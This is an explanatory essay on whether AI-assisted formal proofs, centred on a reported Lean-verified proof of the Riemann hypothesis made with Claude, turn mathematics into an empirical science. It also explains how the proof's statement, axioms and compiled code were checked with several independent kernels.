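# Will AI turn mathematics into an empirical science? The argument and its critics

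## Proof, experiment and the two kinds of knowledge

Philosophers usually treat mathematics as knowledge that does not rest on observation; Moser (2011), in *A priori*, gives it as the standard example. A mathematician can sit in a dark room and reason, without having to look at the sky as an astronomer does. A theorem proved in November 2026 is hard to reconcile with this view. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He published the proof as 17 million lines of computer code, with no paper to explain it. Programs checked the code and accepted it, and a day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. No person has read it from start to finish.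 People know the theorem is true because of what the programs reported, which raises the question of whether they know it by reasoning or by observation. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, describes mathematicians as used to being telescope and astronomer in one, and holds that AI is changing this.

### What the Riemann hypothesis states

A prime number is a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. The primes begin 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and continue without end, but they get rarer as the numbers grow. There are 25 among the first 100 whole numbers and 78,498 among the first million, which is under 8%. A smooth formula, the logarithmic integral, estimates how many primes there are up to any given number. For a million it gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many. Under the Riemann hypothesis, roughly, the estimate for the primes up to x never misses by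 much more than the square root of x, which is 1,000 when x is a million. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes this as the best possible control over the error.

Riemann stated it differently. He studied the zeta function, which begins as the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and which mathematicians extend to almost every complex number s. A complex number has a real part and an imaginary part, so it marks a point on a plane. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the "trivial" zeros, and also at infinitely many other points. According to the hypothesis, all these other points have real part exactly 1/2, so they lie on a single vertical line. One zero off the line would make the hypothesis false, and the error in the prime count would then grow faster than the hypothesis allows.

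### A proof and a thousand sums

Because there are infinitely many zeros, nobody can establish the hypothesis by inspecting them one at a time. A much humbler statement has the same feature: the sum of any two odd numbers is even. A **proof** is an argument showing that a statement follows by logic from accepted starting points. In this case the starting points are the ordinary rules of arithmetic and two definitions. An even number is twice some whole number, and an odd number is one more than twice some whole number. The proof goes like this:

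> We can write any two odd numbers as 2m + 1 and 2n + 1, where m and n are whole numbers. Their sum is 2m + 2n + 2, which equals 2(m + n + 1). Since m + n + 1 is a whole number, the sum is even.

For 7 and 11, m is 3, n is 5 and the sum is twice 9. No step depends on those values, so the proof covers infinitely many pairs in a few lines. Euclid proved a more general version, which Clark University's *Proposition 22* reproduces. It states that the sum of an even number of odd numbers is even. He argued that taking one unit away from each number leaves an even remainder, and that the units taken away are also even in number, so the total is even.

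Suppose that someone who has never seen this proof tells a computer to add a thousand different pairs of odd numbers below 100. Every sum comes out even. Each sum shows that its own pair adds up to an even number, but it doesn't show this for any other pair. The thousand results are equally consistent with the claim that two odd numbers always add up to less than 200, which is false, as 101 and 103 show. The sums alone give no reason to trust one generalisation over the other, whereas the proof shows that the first holds for every pair.

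Logicians call the support that the proof gives **deductive**, meaning that if the premises are true, the conclusion cannot be false. LibreTexts' *Deductive and Inductive Arguments* explains that an argument either succeeds in this way or does not, with no degrees in between. The thousand sums give **inductive** support, which can be stronger or weaker and makes a conclusion more credible without guaranteeing it. (Despite its name, "mathematical induction" is a deductive method. It involves proving that a statement holds for 1, and that whenever it holds for one number it holds for the next.) By long custom, only deduction turns a conjecture into a theorem, as Paseau (2023) describes in *Non-deductive justification in mathematics*. In the eighteenth century, Leonhard Euler warned against accepting properties of numbers "supported by induction alone", in a passage that the philosopher Don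 Fallis quotes.

The odd-number proof is deductive but informal, because it is written in English and the reader has to see why 2m + 2n + 2 equals 2(m + n + 1). In a **formal proof**, every step is written in a fixed symbolic language so that a program can check it by rule. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives a definition he credits to David Hilbert. A formal proof is a list of statements in which each statement B is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". A program can check such a list just by comparing strings of symbols, without using their meaning.

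A **proof assistant** is software that people, and now AI systems, use to write and check formal proofs. Alpöge used Lean, which Leonardo de Moura began developing in 2013. Alpöge's 17 million lines build directly on Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

### Knowledge with and without observation

Deduction and induction differ in how firmly the premises support the conclusion. A second distinction concerns where the support comes from. A person's justification for a belief is **a priori** if it does not rely on observation or experiment, and **a posteriori**, or **empirical**, if it does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori and A Posteriori* contrasts the belief that all bachelors are unmarried, which can be justified without observation, with the belief that it is raining outside, which cannot.

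In an example closer to mathematics, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* contrasts the statement that 2 + 2 = 4 with the statement that two quarts of any liquid added to two quarts of any liquid make four quarts. They look like the same fact, but the second is about liquids. Someone has to pour and measure to find out whether it is true, and for some liquids it isn't.

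"No appeal to observation" applies only to the evidence for a statement. Everyone learned the word "odd" from a teacher or a book, through their eyes and ears. That experience lets a person understand the statement about odd numbers, but it is not evidence that the statement is true. Kant, whose account is the core of the traditional one, made the same distinction. The Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge, A Priori* explains that when he asked about the source of a piece of knowledge, he meant the source of its justification, regardless of what caused the belief.

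Deduction can start from observation, and induction can arguably do without it, although in much of science and mathematics deduction goes with a priori knowledge and induction with observation. A cook who counts six eggs in one box and six in another, and concludes that there are twelve, has reasoned deductively from something she saw. Someone who works out a thousand sums in his head and then generalises has reasoned inductively, arguably without observing anything. So even if mathematicians sometimes rely on induction, it takes a separate argument to show that mathematics rests on observation.

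Most people who know a theorem learned it from a teacher or a textbook and have never worked through its proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the a priori treats testimony and memory as passing on whatever kind of justification the belief originally had. Machines make the case harder, as philosophers noticed long before AI systems could prove anything of interest. In *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970, Kripke considered a computer that reports that a certain number is prime when nobody has done the calculation by hand. People who believe the report, he said, rely on their knowledge of the laws of physics and the construction of the machine, so their evidence is a posteriori. Someone who did the calculation could know the same fact a priori.

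The phrase "a priori truth" suggests that being a priori is a fixed property of a theorem. Kripke therefore thought it better to ask whether a particular person knows something on a priori evidence. For the Riemann hypothesis, we can then ask whether anyone could know the theorem a priori and whether anyone does at present. Answering yes to the first question doesn't settle the second. The first also depends on whom it would be possible for, a question Kripke himself raised, since a being with unlimited patience could read 17 million lines of code and follow every step. Kripke's machine gives an answer, whereas Lean checks a written proof that anyone can inspect line by line, and this difference may matter.

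### Three pairs that are easy to confuse

Moser (1998), in an earlier version of *A priori*, warned against confusing the a priori with the necessary and the certain, among other things. People arguing about AI and mathematics can easily make both mistakes, as well as a third about discovery.

A belief can be **fallible**, meaning open to error, without being empirical. Someone who adds a long column of figures in their head can get the wrong total without observing anything. Similarly, Kripke pointed out that a person can read a proof in a book, think it correct, and be wrong. Plenty of empirical beliefs, meanwhile, are about as secure as beliefs get, such as the belief that it is raining when one is standing in the rain. So "the checking program might contain a bug, therefore the theorem is only empirical knowledge" is a bad argument as it stands, because a possible bug shows only that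 the belief is fallible. To show that the belief is empirical, one has to say what it rests on.

Some philosophers would resist this because they define the a priori more strictly. Philip Kitcher held in 1983 that a person with a priori justification would be entitled to ignore empirical information about the kind of world she lives in. Few long proofs meet that standard, even ones that people have read with care. An author should lose confidence in his proof if a respected expert reports a mistake in step 40, or if he learns that he was feverish when he wrote it, and both are empirical information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry answers that justification depends on the evidence a person has at the time, and that later evidence can take away even a priori justification. This seems right, since on Kitcher's definition most of mathematics would have been empirical well before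 computers, and AI would have changed little. Still, two people who disagree about whether an AI proof gives empirical knowledge may only be using different definitions of the a priori.

**Necessary and a priori.** A truth is necessary if it could not have been otherwise, however anyone comes to know it. Many philosophers think that water is necessarily H₂O, since nothing with a different make-up would be water, yet it took chemistry to discover this. Kripke's mathematical example was Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. He argued that the conjecture is either necessarily true or necessarily false, but nobody had proved or refuted it when he spoke, so nobody knew a priori which it was. The Riemann hypothesis is likewise necessarily true if it is true, but this does not show that the people who now believe it have a priori grounds.

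**How a result was found and what justifies it.** Philosophers separate the context of discovery from the context of justification. Suppose a child notices on a calculator that odd numbers keep adding up to even ones, and then finds the proof. She found the statement by trial and error, but the proof justifies it. George Pólya thought all mathematics begins this way, writing in a preface that appears in Cut the Knot's *Induction and Analogy in Mathematics* that "you have to guess a mathematical theorem before you prove it". Riemann did much the same in 1859. He knew that a few of the zeros lay on the line and called it very probable that all of them did. After some quick failed attempts, he put the search for a proof aside because he did not need one for his immediate purpose.

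The distinction limits what anyone can infer from how mathematicians work. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics* observes, hardly anybody denies that mathematicians do more than deduce. To challenge the traditional view, a critic has to show that something other than deduction helps to justify the results. In Alpöge's own account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. Any guessing this involved is part of how the proof was found and does not help to justify it. A proof that came to someone in a dream would be just as good if every step followed.

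## The claim and the arguments for it

Writers who hold that AI is turning mathematics into a science do not all mean the same thing. They make four different claims, and a person can accept one and reject another:

- a claim about justification, that people will believe theorems because they have observed machines accepting the proofs;
- a claim about standards, that mathematicians will come to accept evidence that falls short of proof;
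- a claim about practice, that people will experiment while machines do the proving;
- a claim about the nature of mathematics, that it was a science all along and AI makes this visible.

Only the claim about justification implies that AI will make mathematical knowledge empirical. Evidence short of proof can come from mental calculation, and experimenting may just be a way of finding theorems. AI also has not turned mathematics into a science if it always was one.

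Cutts's comparison of the mathematician to both a telescope and an astronomer fits two of these claims. An astronomer believes that Saturn has rings because of what the telescope shows, and a mathematician who relies on a proof-checking program believes a theorem because of the program's output. An astronomer also chooses where to point the telescope, as a mathematician might choose what to ask an AI.

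Cutts writes mostly about belief. She responds to a complaint she often saw on social media after Alpöge's announcement, that code no human can understand is not a proof. She points out that this is a claim about what counts as evidence that a statement is true. She estimates that reading the 17 million lines at the speed of ordinary prose, eight hours a day, would take more than 13 working years. But she thinks anyone who accepts Lean as reliable cannot deny that this is a proof. If so, belief in the Riemann hypothesis now depends on trusting an instrument, and Cutts thinks mathematics after AI might look much more like natural science.

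### People experiment and machines prove

The claim about practice needs the fewest philosophical assumptions. Tiago Veríssimo, a doctoral student at Newcastle University, makes it in a blog essay, Proofs and Prompts' *Mathematics* (2026). He used to think of mathematics as purely deductive, and he says mathematicians did work that way until very recently. Now that AI is getting faster and better at proving theorems, he asks what is left for people to do, and answers "mathematical experiments". A researcher would learn a lot of mathematics, explore whatever seems curious, give the exploration to an AI system and get formal conclusions back.

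Some of these experiments are familiar, such as working out examples by hand or by computer. Others, which Veríssimo calls conceptual, start from an informed hunch. In his example, a person feels that differentiable functions (roughly, those whose graphs have a definite slope everywhere) must be continuous, meaning their graphs have no jumps. The AI replies that they are and begins to explain. Veríssimo suggests judging researchers by their reasons for having a particular hunch and for asking the next question.

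Veríssimo describes the change as an "epistemic flip", but he also grants that "the actual truth comes only after verifying the AI proof". The flip therefore isn't really epistemic, because the hunch helps someone find the theorem but the verified proof still justifies it. The change is in who does which job, and even that division of labor may not last. Veríssimo expects AI to acquire "taste" with training, and an AI with taste could run the experiments too.

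Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, give a better reason to expect this division of labour. They think computers may increasingly produce the verified proofs, leaving people to concentrate on motivation, rules of thumb, experimental evidence and the trial and error that leads to a working argument. A program can check a proof automatically, so developers can train an AI system by rewarding correct proofs, but the quality of a motivation is much harder to score. Mathematicians also tend to publish their successes rather than their failed attempts, so AI systems have fewer failed attempts to learn from.

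Mathematicians who already experiment with computers don't necessarily see AI provers as part of the same activity. *Experimental mathematics* means computing examples to find conjectures or gather evidence for them. *New Directions in Irrationality* (2026), which uses such methods, describes the field as "completely disjoined" from modern AI for mathematics. Its reason is that experimenters have always used the computer to improve human understanding, by supplying examples where the work gets technically demanding. This is a reason not to count the Riemann proof itself as experimental mathematics just because a computer produced it, but it doesn't refute Veríssimo, who wants people to go on experimenting.

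### Evidence short of proof

Earlier computer proofs seem at first to support the claim about standards. Klowden and Tao discuss the proofs of the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The conjecture states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's stack of oranges. Both proofs caused controversy because checking them fully by hand was impractical.

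Mathematicians gradually developed ways to establish confidence in proofs of this kind. Authors provide code that others can rerun. They confine the computation to clearly stated lemmas, or intermediate results, separate from the conceptual argument. They also publish extra data and "checksums" that others can use to test the computer's output. Klowden and Tao conclude that this in effect moved the standards of proof towards those of the natural sciences, where both theoretical argument and well-conducted experiment can establish a truth.

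An experimental physicist would recognise all these precautions, but they are meant to show that the computer correctly carried out a calculation that the proof needs. If it did, the four-colour theorem follows deductively. Nobody asked mathematicians to accept the theorem because four colours had been enough for a great many maps. The way mathematicians make sure that they have a proof therefore moved towards natural science, which supports the claim about justification more than the claim about standards. Evidence for the claim about standards would have to come from cases where mathematicians accept a statement as established without a proof.

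The case of the Riemann hypothesis suggests the opposite. According to *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, by the pseudonymous neuroscientist Neuroskeptic (2026), mathematicians already thought the hypothesis almost certainly true. But they still treated it as an unsolved problem.

A rival proof by Alessandro Masullo, which ran to 940 pages and involved no AI, received no more leniency. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) recounts how about ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, and showed that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Mathematicians accepted Claude's proof rather than Masullo's, although nobody has read all of Claude's and a person could read Masullo's in a few weeks.

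Formal checking has arguably raised the standard of proof. Klowden and Tao admit that referees do not always check a long paper line by line, and that experienced mathematicians rely partly on an argument's "smell", their first impression of whether it is convincing. By contrast, Tao (2026) writes in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* that the correctness of a formally verified proof "no longer depends on the reputation or the diligence of its author". Readers of a laboratory report depend on the diligence of the people who ran the experiment, so in this respect formal proof takes mathematics further from natural science.

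The claim about standards could still come true later. AI systems are getting better at guessing the answers to very complex questions without anything resembling a proof, and Klowden and Tao say mathematicians will need agreed ways to cite such guesses. They also think mathematicians may borrow methods from the experimental sciences, such as statistical analysis of data. When Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn proposed a field of speculative "theoretical mathematics" in the 1990s, most mathematicians disliked the idea, partly because they had seen the bad work that appears when people stop insisting on proof. Klowden and Tao think speculation becomes safer once machines can supply trustworthy proofs. But they expect deductive arguments to remain the core of mathematics, with the new kinds of evidence supporting them.

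### Mathematics as the study of computations

Asvin G., a mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, holds that mathematics is an experimental science already. Asvin G (2025), in *The Second Machine Turn*, describes a cycle in which mathematicians compute and notice unexpected patterns, devise concepts to explain them, and use proof to verify that the explanation predicts the patterns correctly. A longer essay, *Computational Platonism* (2025), spells out what the experiments are. Adding whole numbers, for example, takes two rules, in which S means "the number after":

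> n + 0 → n
>
> n + S(m) → S(n + m)

To add 2 and 2, we write the second 2 as S(1). The second rule turns 2 + S(1) into S(2 + 1), and using it again gives S(S(2 + 0)). The first rule then reduces this to S(S(2)), which is 4. The rules are instructions, so they are neither true nor false. Someone carries them out and observes the result, and anyone who repeats the procedure, on paper or on a computer, gets the same result. These results can also form surprising patterns. In the 1790s Gauss noticed in tables of primes that the proportion of primes near a large number X is roughly 1/log X, long before anyone had a theory to explain it.

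In this argument, axioms are like scientific theories. The statement that n + m always equals m + n covers infinitely many additions, so nobody can check it by doing them all. Mathematicians prove it with the axiom of induction, which no finite number of results can establish either. Asvin G thinks such an axiom could turn out to be wrong, as Newton's theory did.

Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency. Yet almost every mathematician is confident that the usual axioms of arithmetic will never lead to a contradiction. Asvin G sees this as confidence in a law of nature, based on an enormous number of derivations that have never produced a contradiction. Mathematicians are slightly less sure of standard set theory than of arithmetic, and less sure still of various proposed additions to set theory. Kenneth Kunen refuted one such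 addition by deriving a contradiction from it.

If all this is right, AI has not changed what kind of knowledge mathematics is, because following a proof with a pencil and running Lean are both computations, and so both are experiments. Asvin G did foresee a change in how mathematicians work. In July 2025, *The Second Machine Turn* described a hypothetical AI that proves the Riemann hypothesis in 10,000 machine-verified pages that no human could follow. Sixteen months later, the AI-written draft that Alpöge decided not to publish ran to 250,000 pages. One future Asvin G considered was a split between human mathematics, which would accept only proofs that give insight, and machine mathematics, which would pursue truth by any means. The two might be related like theoretical and experimental physics. In *Mathematics as Natural Science in the Era of AI*, Siddhartha Gadgil sees AI with formal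 checking as a great opportunity for people who take a natural-science view.

The appeal to repeatable and surprising results is weak. Mental arithmetic also gives repeatable and sometimes surprising results, and it involves no observation. Asvin G answers that even mental arithmetic is a physical process. But all thinking is a physical process, and the process that enables someone to reason isn't her evidence for the conclusion.

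The point about consistency is harder to answer, because any proof that arithmetic is consistent has to assume something that cannot be proved in arithmetic. But the point concerns only the axioms. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes mathematics as establishing conclusions "relative to axioms", and deriving a theorem from the axioms could be a priori even if people's trust in the axioms is not. The point also applies as much to the few lines about odd numbers as to 17 million lines of Lean.

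### The argument from unread proofs

That leaves the claim about justification, which depends on something new: important theorems whose proofs nobody has read. In steps, the argument for it goes like this:

1. People accept an unread proof because programs have reported that it is correct.
2. They know about the report by observation.
3. A belief that rests on observation is empirical.
4. People will accept a growing share of mathematics in this way.
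5. So mathematics is becoming an empirical science.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko drew much the same conclusion from the four-colour theorem in 1979.

Step 1 is a largely accurate description of what people do. *Truth Without Comprehension* (2025) argues that the mathematical community increasingly accepts as true results that individual mathematicians cannot comprehend. As a small example, when OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical papers, McBurnett downloaded all the formal proofs and checked them with his own tools, and he says he didn't understand any of them.

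Some mathematicians refuse to call such a thing a proof. Cutts quotes Jordan Ellenberg, who said a year before Alpöge's announcement that a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not count as one, adding "I just don't care that that exists". He thinks the point of a proof is to produce understanding. But Ellenberg could say this and still believe the hypothesis, presumably because of the programs. His objection refutes step 1 only if accepting a proof means more than believing what it proves.

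People may also come to read proofs that no one has read yet. McBurnett reports that within days, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the Riemann proof in about 300,000 lines. Reading it at Cutts's speed would take roughly 60 working days, and understanding it would take far longer. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo published a 265-page exposition, which AI systems wrote at his direction. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account that lists exactly which steps readers must still take on trust. Anyone who works through a complete proof no longer needs the programs' report, so step 1 becomes false for that person. This may not happen for most theorems, since few are as famous as this one.

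Step 2 is hard to deny, because people see the report on a screen or read about it. Step 3 is true by definition. The weak point is the link between them, because step 2 is about the report, while step 3 has to apply to the belief in the theorem. The argument therefore also needs the assumption that this belief is based on the report.

Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, reject that assumption, following the philosopher Tyler Burge. They compare the computer to a mathematician's memory. Halfway through a proof, she may recall that she has already proved a lemma. They grant that searching her memory resembles an empirical investigation. But she then infers the lemma from the reasoning she remembers, without using any premise about how reliable her brain is. Similarly, someone who uses a proof-checker infers the theorem from the reasoning the program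 carried out, provided people understand how the program works. Trusting a thermometer is different because it relies on more than reasoning.

Cutts's comparison therefore depends on whether Lean is more like a telescope or a memory. She mentions that it is good practice to run a Lean proof through several *kernels*, the small programs that accept or reject each step, in case the code passes only because of a quirk in one of them. This makes Lean seem more like a telescope, since an astronomer might likewise confirm a faint object with a second instrument, but it doesn't show that the knowledge is empirical, because a careful person also adds up a column of figures twice. If Duede and Davey are right, the argument about justification fails, but people could still spend their days experimenting as Veríssimo describes.

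Step 4 is a forecast, and it looks likely to come true if we only count theorems. Tao expects "proof abundance", with verified AI proofs accumulating faster than people can write readable versions of them. The online database of Erdős problems already has dozens of AI-generated submissions, and some submitters say they aren't qualified to vouch for what they sent in.

A critic can reply that counting theorems is the wrong measure. According to *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a Lean-verified proof becomes mathematics only after people have criticised it, stripped out its "mechanical bloat" and integrated it into human understanding. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) argues that a proof's value as a source of knowledge does not come from its correctness. Tao also lists several stages after verification. In the last, a result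 gets "its right proof rather than its first proof" and enters the textbooks.

On this account, the unread proofs that accumulate are not yet part of mathematics. The objection also affects the claim about practice, because people could work on digesting what the machines have proved instead of experimenting. But research may move on before they have done so. Within ten days of Alpöge's announcement, the company Axiom had extended the method of the Riemann proof to a more general hypothesis, for whole families of number fields, though its result still depends on three published theorems. If people and machines are already building on a proof, it seems odd to say that it isn't part of mathematics yet.

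Step 5 needs a further assumption about what makes a whole subject empirical. Neuroskeptic sees a sharp contrast between mathematics and natural science, because a proof that Lean has accepted deserves "100% confidence" and data never do. But the argument is about what justifies beliefs, not how secure they are.

Ordinary teaching is a bigger problem for step 5. People have always taken theorems on trust from teachers and textbooks, and hardly anyone has concluded from this that mathematics is an empirical science. A defender of the argument can answer that this trust ultimately rested on people who had followed the proofs. No one had followed the Riemann proof when Lean accepted it.

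## How computers check a proof that nobody has read

Lean's kernel checks a 17-million-line proof in much the same way as a one-line proof. The short proof below, adapted from the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*, shows that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. In the proof, ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then".

```
theorem and_swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
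  fun h => And.intro h.right h.left
```

The first line is the statement and the second is the proof. Every expression in Lean has a *type*, meaning the kind of thing it is. The number 7, for instance, has the type of whole numbers. A statement is a type too, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. So the kernel works out the type of the second line and compares it with the first:

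1. The words `fun h` mean "suppose we have a proof of p ∧ q, and call it h".
2. By the rule for taking an "and" apart, `h.right` is a proof of q and `h.left` is a proof of p.
3. `And.intro` combines two proofs into a proof of "the first statement and the second". Here it gets the proof of q first and the proof of p second, so the result is a proof of q ∧ p.
4. An expression that turns any proof of p ∧ q into a proof of q ∧ p is a proof of p ∧ q → q ∧ p.

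This matches the first line, so the kernel accepts the proof. If we swap `h.left` and `h.right`, step 3 gives a proof of p ∧ q instead, which doesn't match, so the kernel rejects the proof. The theorem is still true. A rejection only means that this expression doesn't prove it.

None of these steps depends on who wrote the proof. If someone tells us that 8,051 is 83 times 97, we can multiply the numbers ourselves, whether or not that person is honest. In longer proofs, people and AI systems mostly write commands that tell Lean what kind of expression to look for. A part of Lean called the elaborator then turns these commands into full expressions. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes the elaborator as "untrusted by design". Someone submitting a bad proof could bypass it and write the compiled files directly, so the kernel has to catch bad expressions without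 the elaborator's help.

In *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of The Lean Language Reference, Lean's developers put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberate attempts to mislead, and recommend their strictest checks for both.

### The release of 20 November

Alpöge announced the Riemann proof in a four-page note that describes the mathematics only in fragments. According to Maier's summary, the argument derives from Stepanov's method, which proves an analogous hypothesis about curves over finite number systems. That method uses polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point, and it isn't obvious what "many times over" could mean for the ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating this feature with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. The work lasted from 6 October to 16 November.

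The proof came as a 14-part archive of 175,187 files, with about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no explanatory comments. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He withheld the 250,000-page prose draft, which a referee could hardly have worked through anyway.

Volunteers turned instead to four questions from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), published eight days earlier on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The post explains what to ask when someone says that a theorem is correct because Lean has checked it: whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid. By the afternoon of 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities had answered yes to all four.

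### Whether the statement is the right one

A program can compare one formal statement with another, but it can't check whether a formal statement matches what mathematicians have in mind, so a person has to read the statement.

The Xena post shows how easily a formal statement can be wrong. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The post gives a short Lean version that looks right but is false, because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and the equation holds when a, b and c are all 0. Lean still compiles the statement because it is well formed.

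In that case people would notice the mistake, since nobody could prove the statement without exploiting a bug. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous. Suppose a formal version of the Riemann hypothesis covered only zeros with real part greater than 1. Mathematicians have long known that there aren't any, so the statement would be easy to prove and every checker would accept the proof.

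Alpöge's main theorem uses a definition that was already in Mathlib. Apart from the symbols that join its parts, it reads as follows:

| Part of the definition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s, |
| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if the zeta function is zero at s, |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s is not −2, −4, −6 or another negative even number, |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s is not 1, |
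| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is 1/2. |

The third row excludes the trivial zeros. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so n + 1 starts at 1 and the first excluded number is −2. Without this clause, −2 would be a counterexample, because its real part is not 1/2.

The fourth row is there because of a quirk of Lean. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give zeta a value of about −0.977 there. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* tells how the clause excluding 1 got into the definition. David Loeffler, who built Mathlib's zeta function with Michael Stoll, first announced a version without it, and Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem at 1. If the arbitrary value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero off the line, and the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would have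 been trivially false. Because the value isn't 0, the versions with and without the clause are equivalent, and the page gives a Lean proof of this.

The definition is correct only if the function it calls `riemannZeta` is defined correctly, and that function's definition rests on further definitions. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities, experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement carefully. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) also reports that the same project produced a formal proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, such as 3, 7, 11, 15, .... This is indirect evidence for the definitions, because the project probably could not have proved known results like this one if the definitions had been badly wrong.

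The release contains four more headline theorems. One restates the Riemann hypothesis, and three concern Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function. Alpöge wrote the statements of these four theorems, so they had received less scrutiny. Two of the three about L-functions must require the real part to be strictly greater than 0, because some of these functions have zeros with real part exactly 0. All five statements and the list of axioms take up about twenty-four lines. A reader who wants to know what the 17 million lines prove can start there, though the meaning of those twenty-four lines depends on the version of Mathlib used. The shorter rewriting by Luke Sernau and colleagues uses a different version. Sutherland compared the two and found that the top-level definitions matched but some lower-level ones differed, and said that nobody had formally checked that they were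 equivalent.

The Riemann hypothesis is an easy case because Mathlib already had a definition of the zeta function. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions needed to state this theorem fill about 5,600 lines of an AI-written library. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases on the list, and thought that by far the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's system had proved it. This is reasonable up to a point, since a wrong definition could easily have made the theorem false and therefore unprovable. But if a wrong definition let too many groups onto the list, the theorem would become easier to prove.

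### Compiling the code and comparing the statements

Compiling the library means running Lean on all its files, so that the elaborator builds the full expressions and passes them to the kernel. This can require a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked the Xena post's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he declined to vouch for anything until the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Compiling can also be risky, because Lean code can run other programs while it compiles and could in theory delete the user's files, so he used a *sandbox*, a sealed-off part of the computer.

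Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files (Lean calls them modules) of the Riemann proof without an error. Sutherland (2026) recorded this and the later checks in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a page he last updated at 22:05 UTC on the day of the release. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the files too, and their computers produced the same export, a file that lists every definition and proof in full and takes up about 62 gigabytes when unpacked. The export contains only data, so any malicious code in the original files can't run when a checker reads it.

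A library can compile and still have gaps. An author can write the word `sorry` in place of a missing proof, or declare a new axiom that says whatever is convenient. Lean can list the axioms that a theorem depends on, and a `sorry` shows up in the list. For all five headline theorems, Sutherland found only Lean's three standard axioms:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
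- `Quot.sound`: when we sort objects into classes, equivalent objects belong to the same class.
- `Classical.choice`: we can pick a member of any collection that isn't empty.

The third question differs from the first because, even if Mathlib's definition is right, the theorem at the end of Alpöge's library might have been a different one. Lean lets authors change its notation, so a line can look like the Riemann hypothesis and mean something else. Code can also prove less than a paper claims without any trickery. In OpenAI's batch of mathematical papers, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, but by the Xena post's count about 38 of these formalisations did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claimed to prove a conjecture that had been open since 1960, while its code proved a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw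 "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

To rule this out for the Riemann proof, volunteers wrote the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. They used two independent programs to compare it with the statement proved in Alpöge's library, and both found a match. Sutherland's comparison covered all five theorems. Even with the proofs left blank, the file of statements contained 51,692 *declarations* (single definitions, theorems or axioms), because it had to include the mathematics that the statements depend on.

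### The checkers and their results

The last question is whether every step follows. Lean's official kernel had already accepted the proof during compilation, but a single program might have a bug. Volunteers therefore also used other kernels, or *checkers*, some of them in different programming languages. On the first day Sutherland had these results:

| Checker | What it checked | Result | Time |
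|---|---|---|---|
| leanchecker (Lean's official kernel) | 175,187 modules, one by one | accepted all | finished about 18:17 UTC |
| nanoda, written in Rust | the full export | accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche, newer version | the full export, 1,468,418 declarations | accepted all | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
| lean4lean | 175,187 modules, one by one | accepted all, five on a second run | finished about 21:55 UTC |
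| Official kernel, standard and hardened versions | the full export | still running | no verdict yet |
| con-leche and con-ron, older versions | the full export | declined | no verdict |

(A thread is one of the streams of work that a computer runs in parallel. The official kernel uses only one, which is why it took so long on the full export.)

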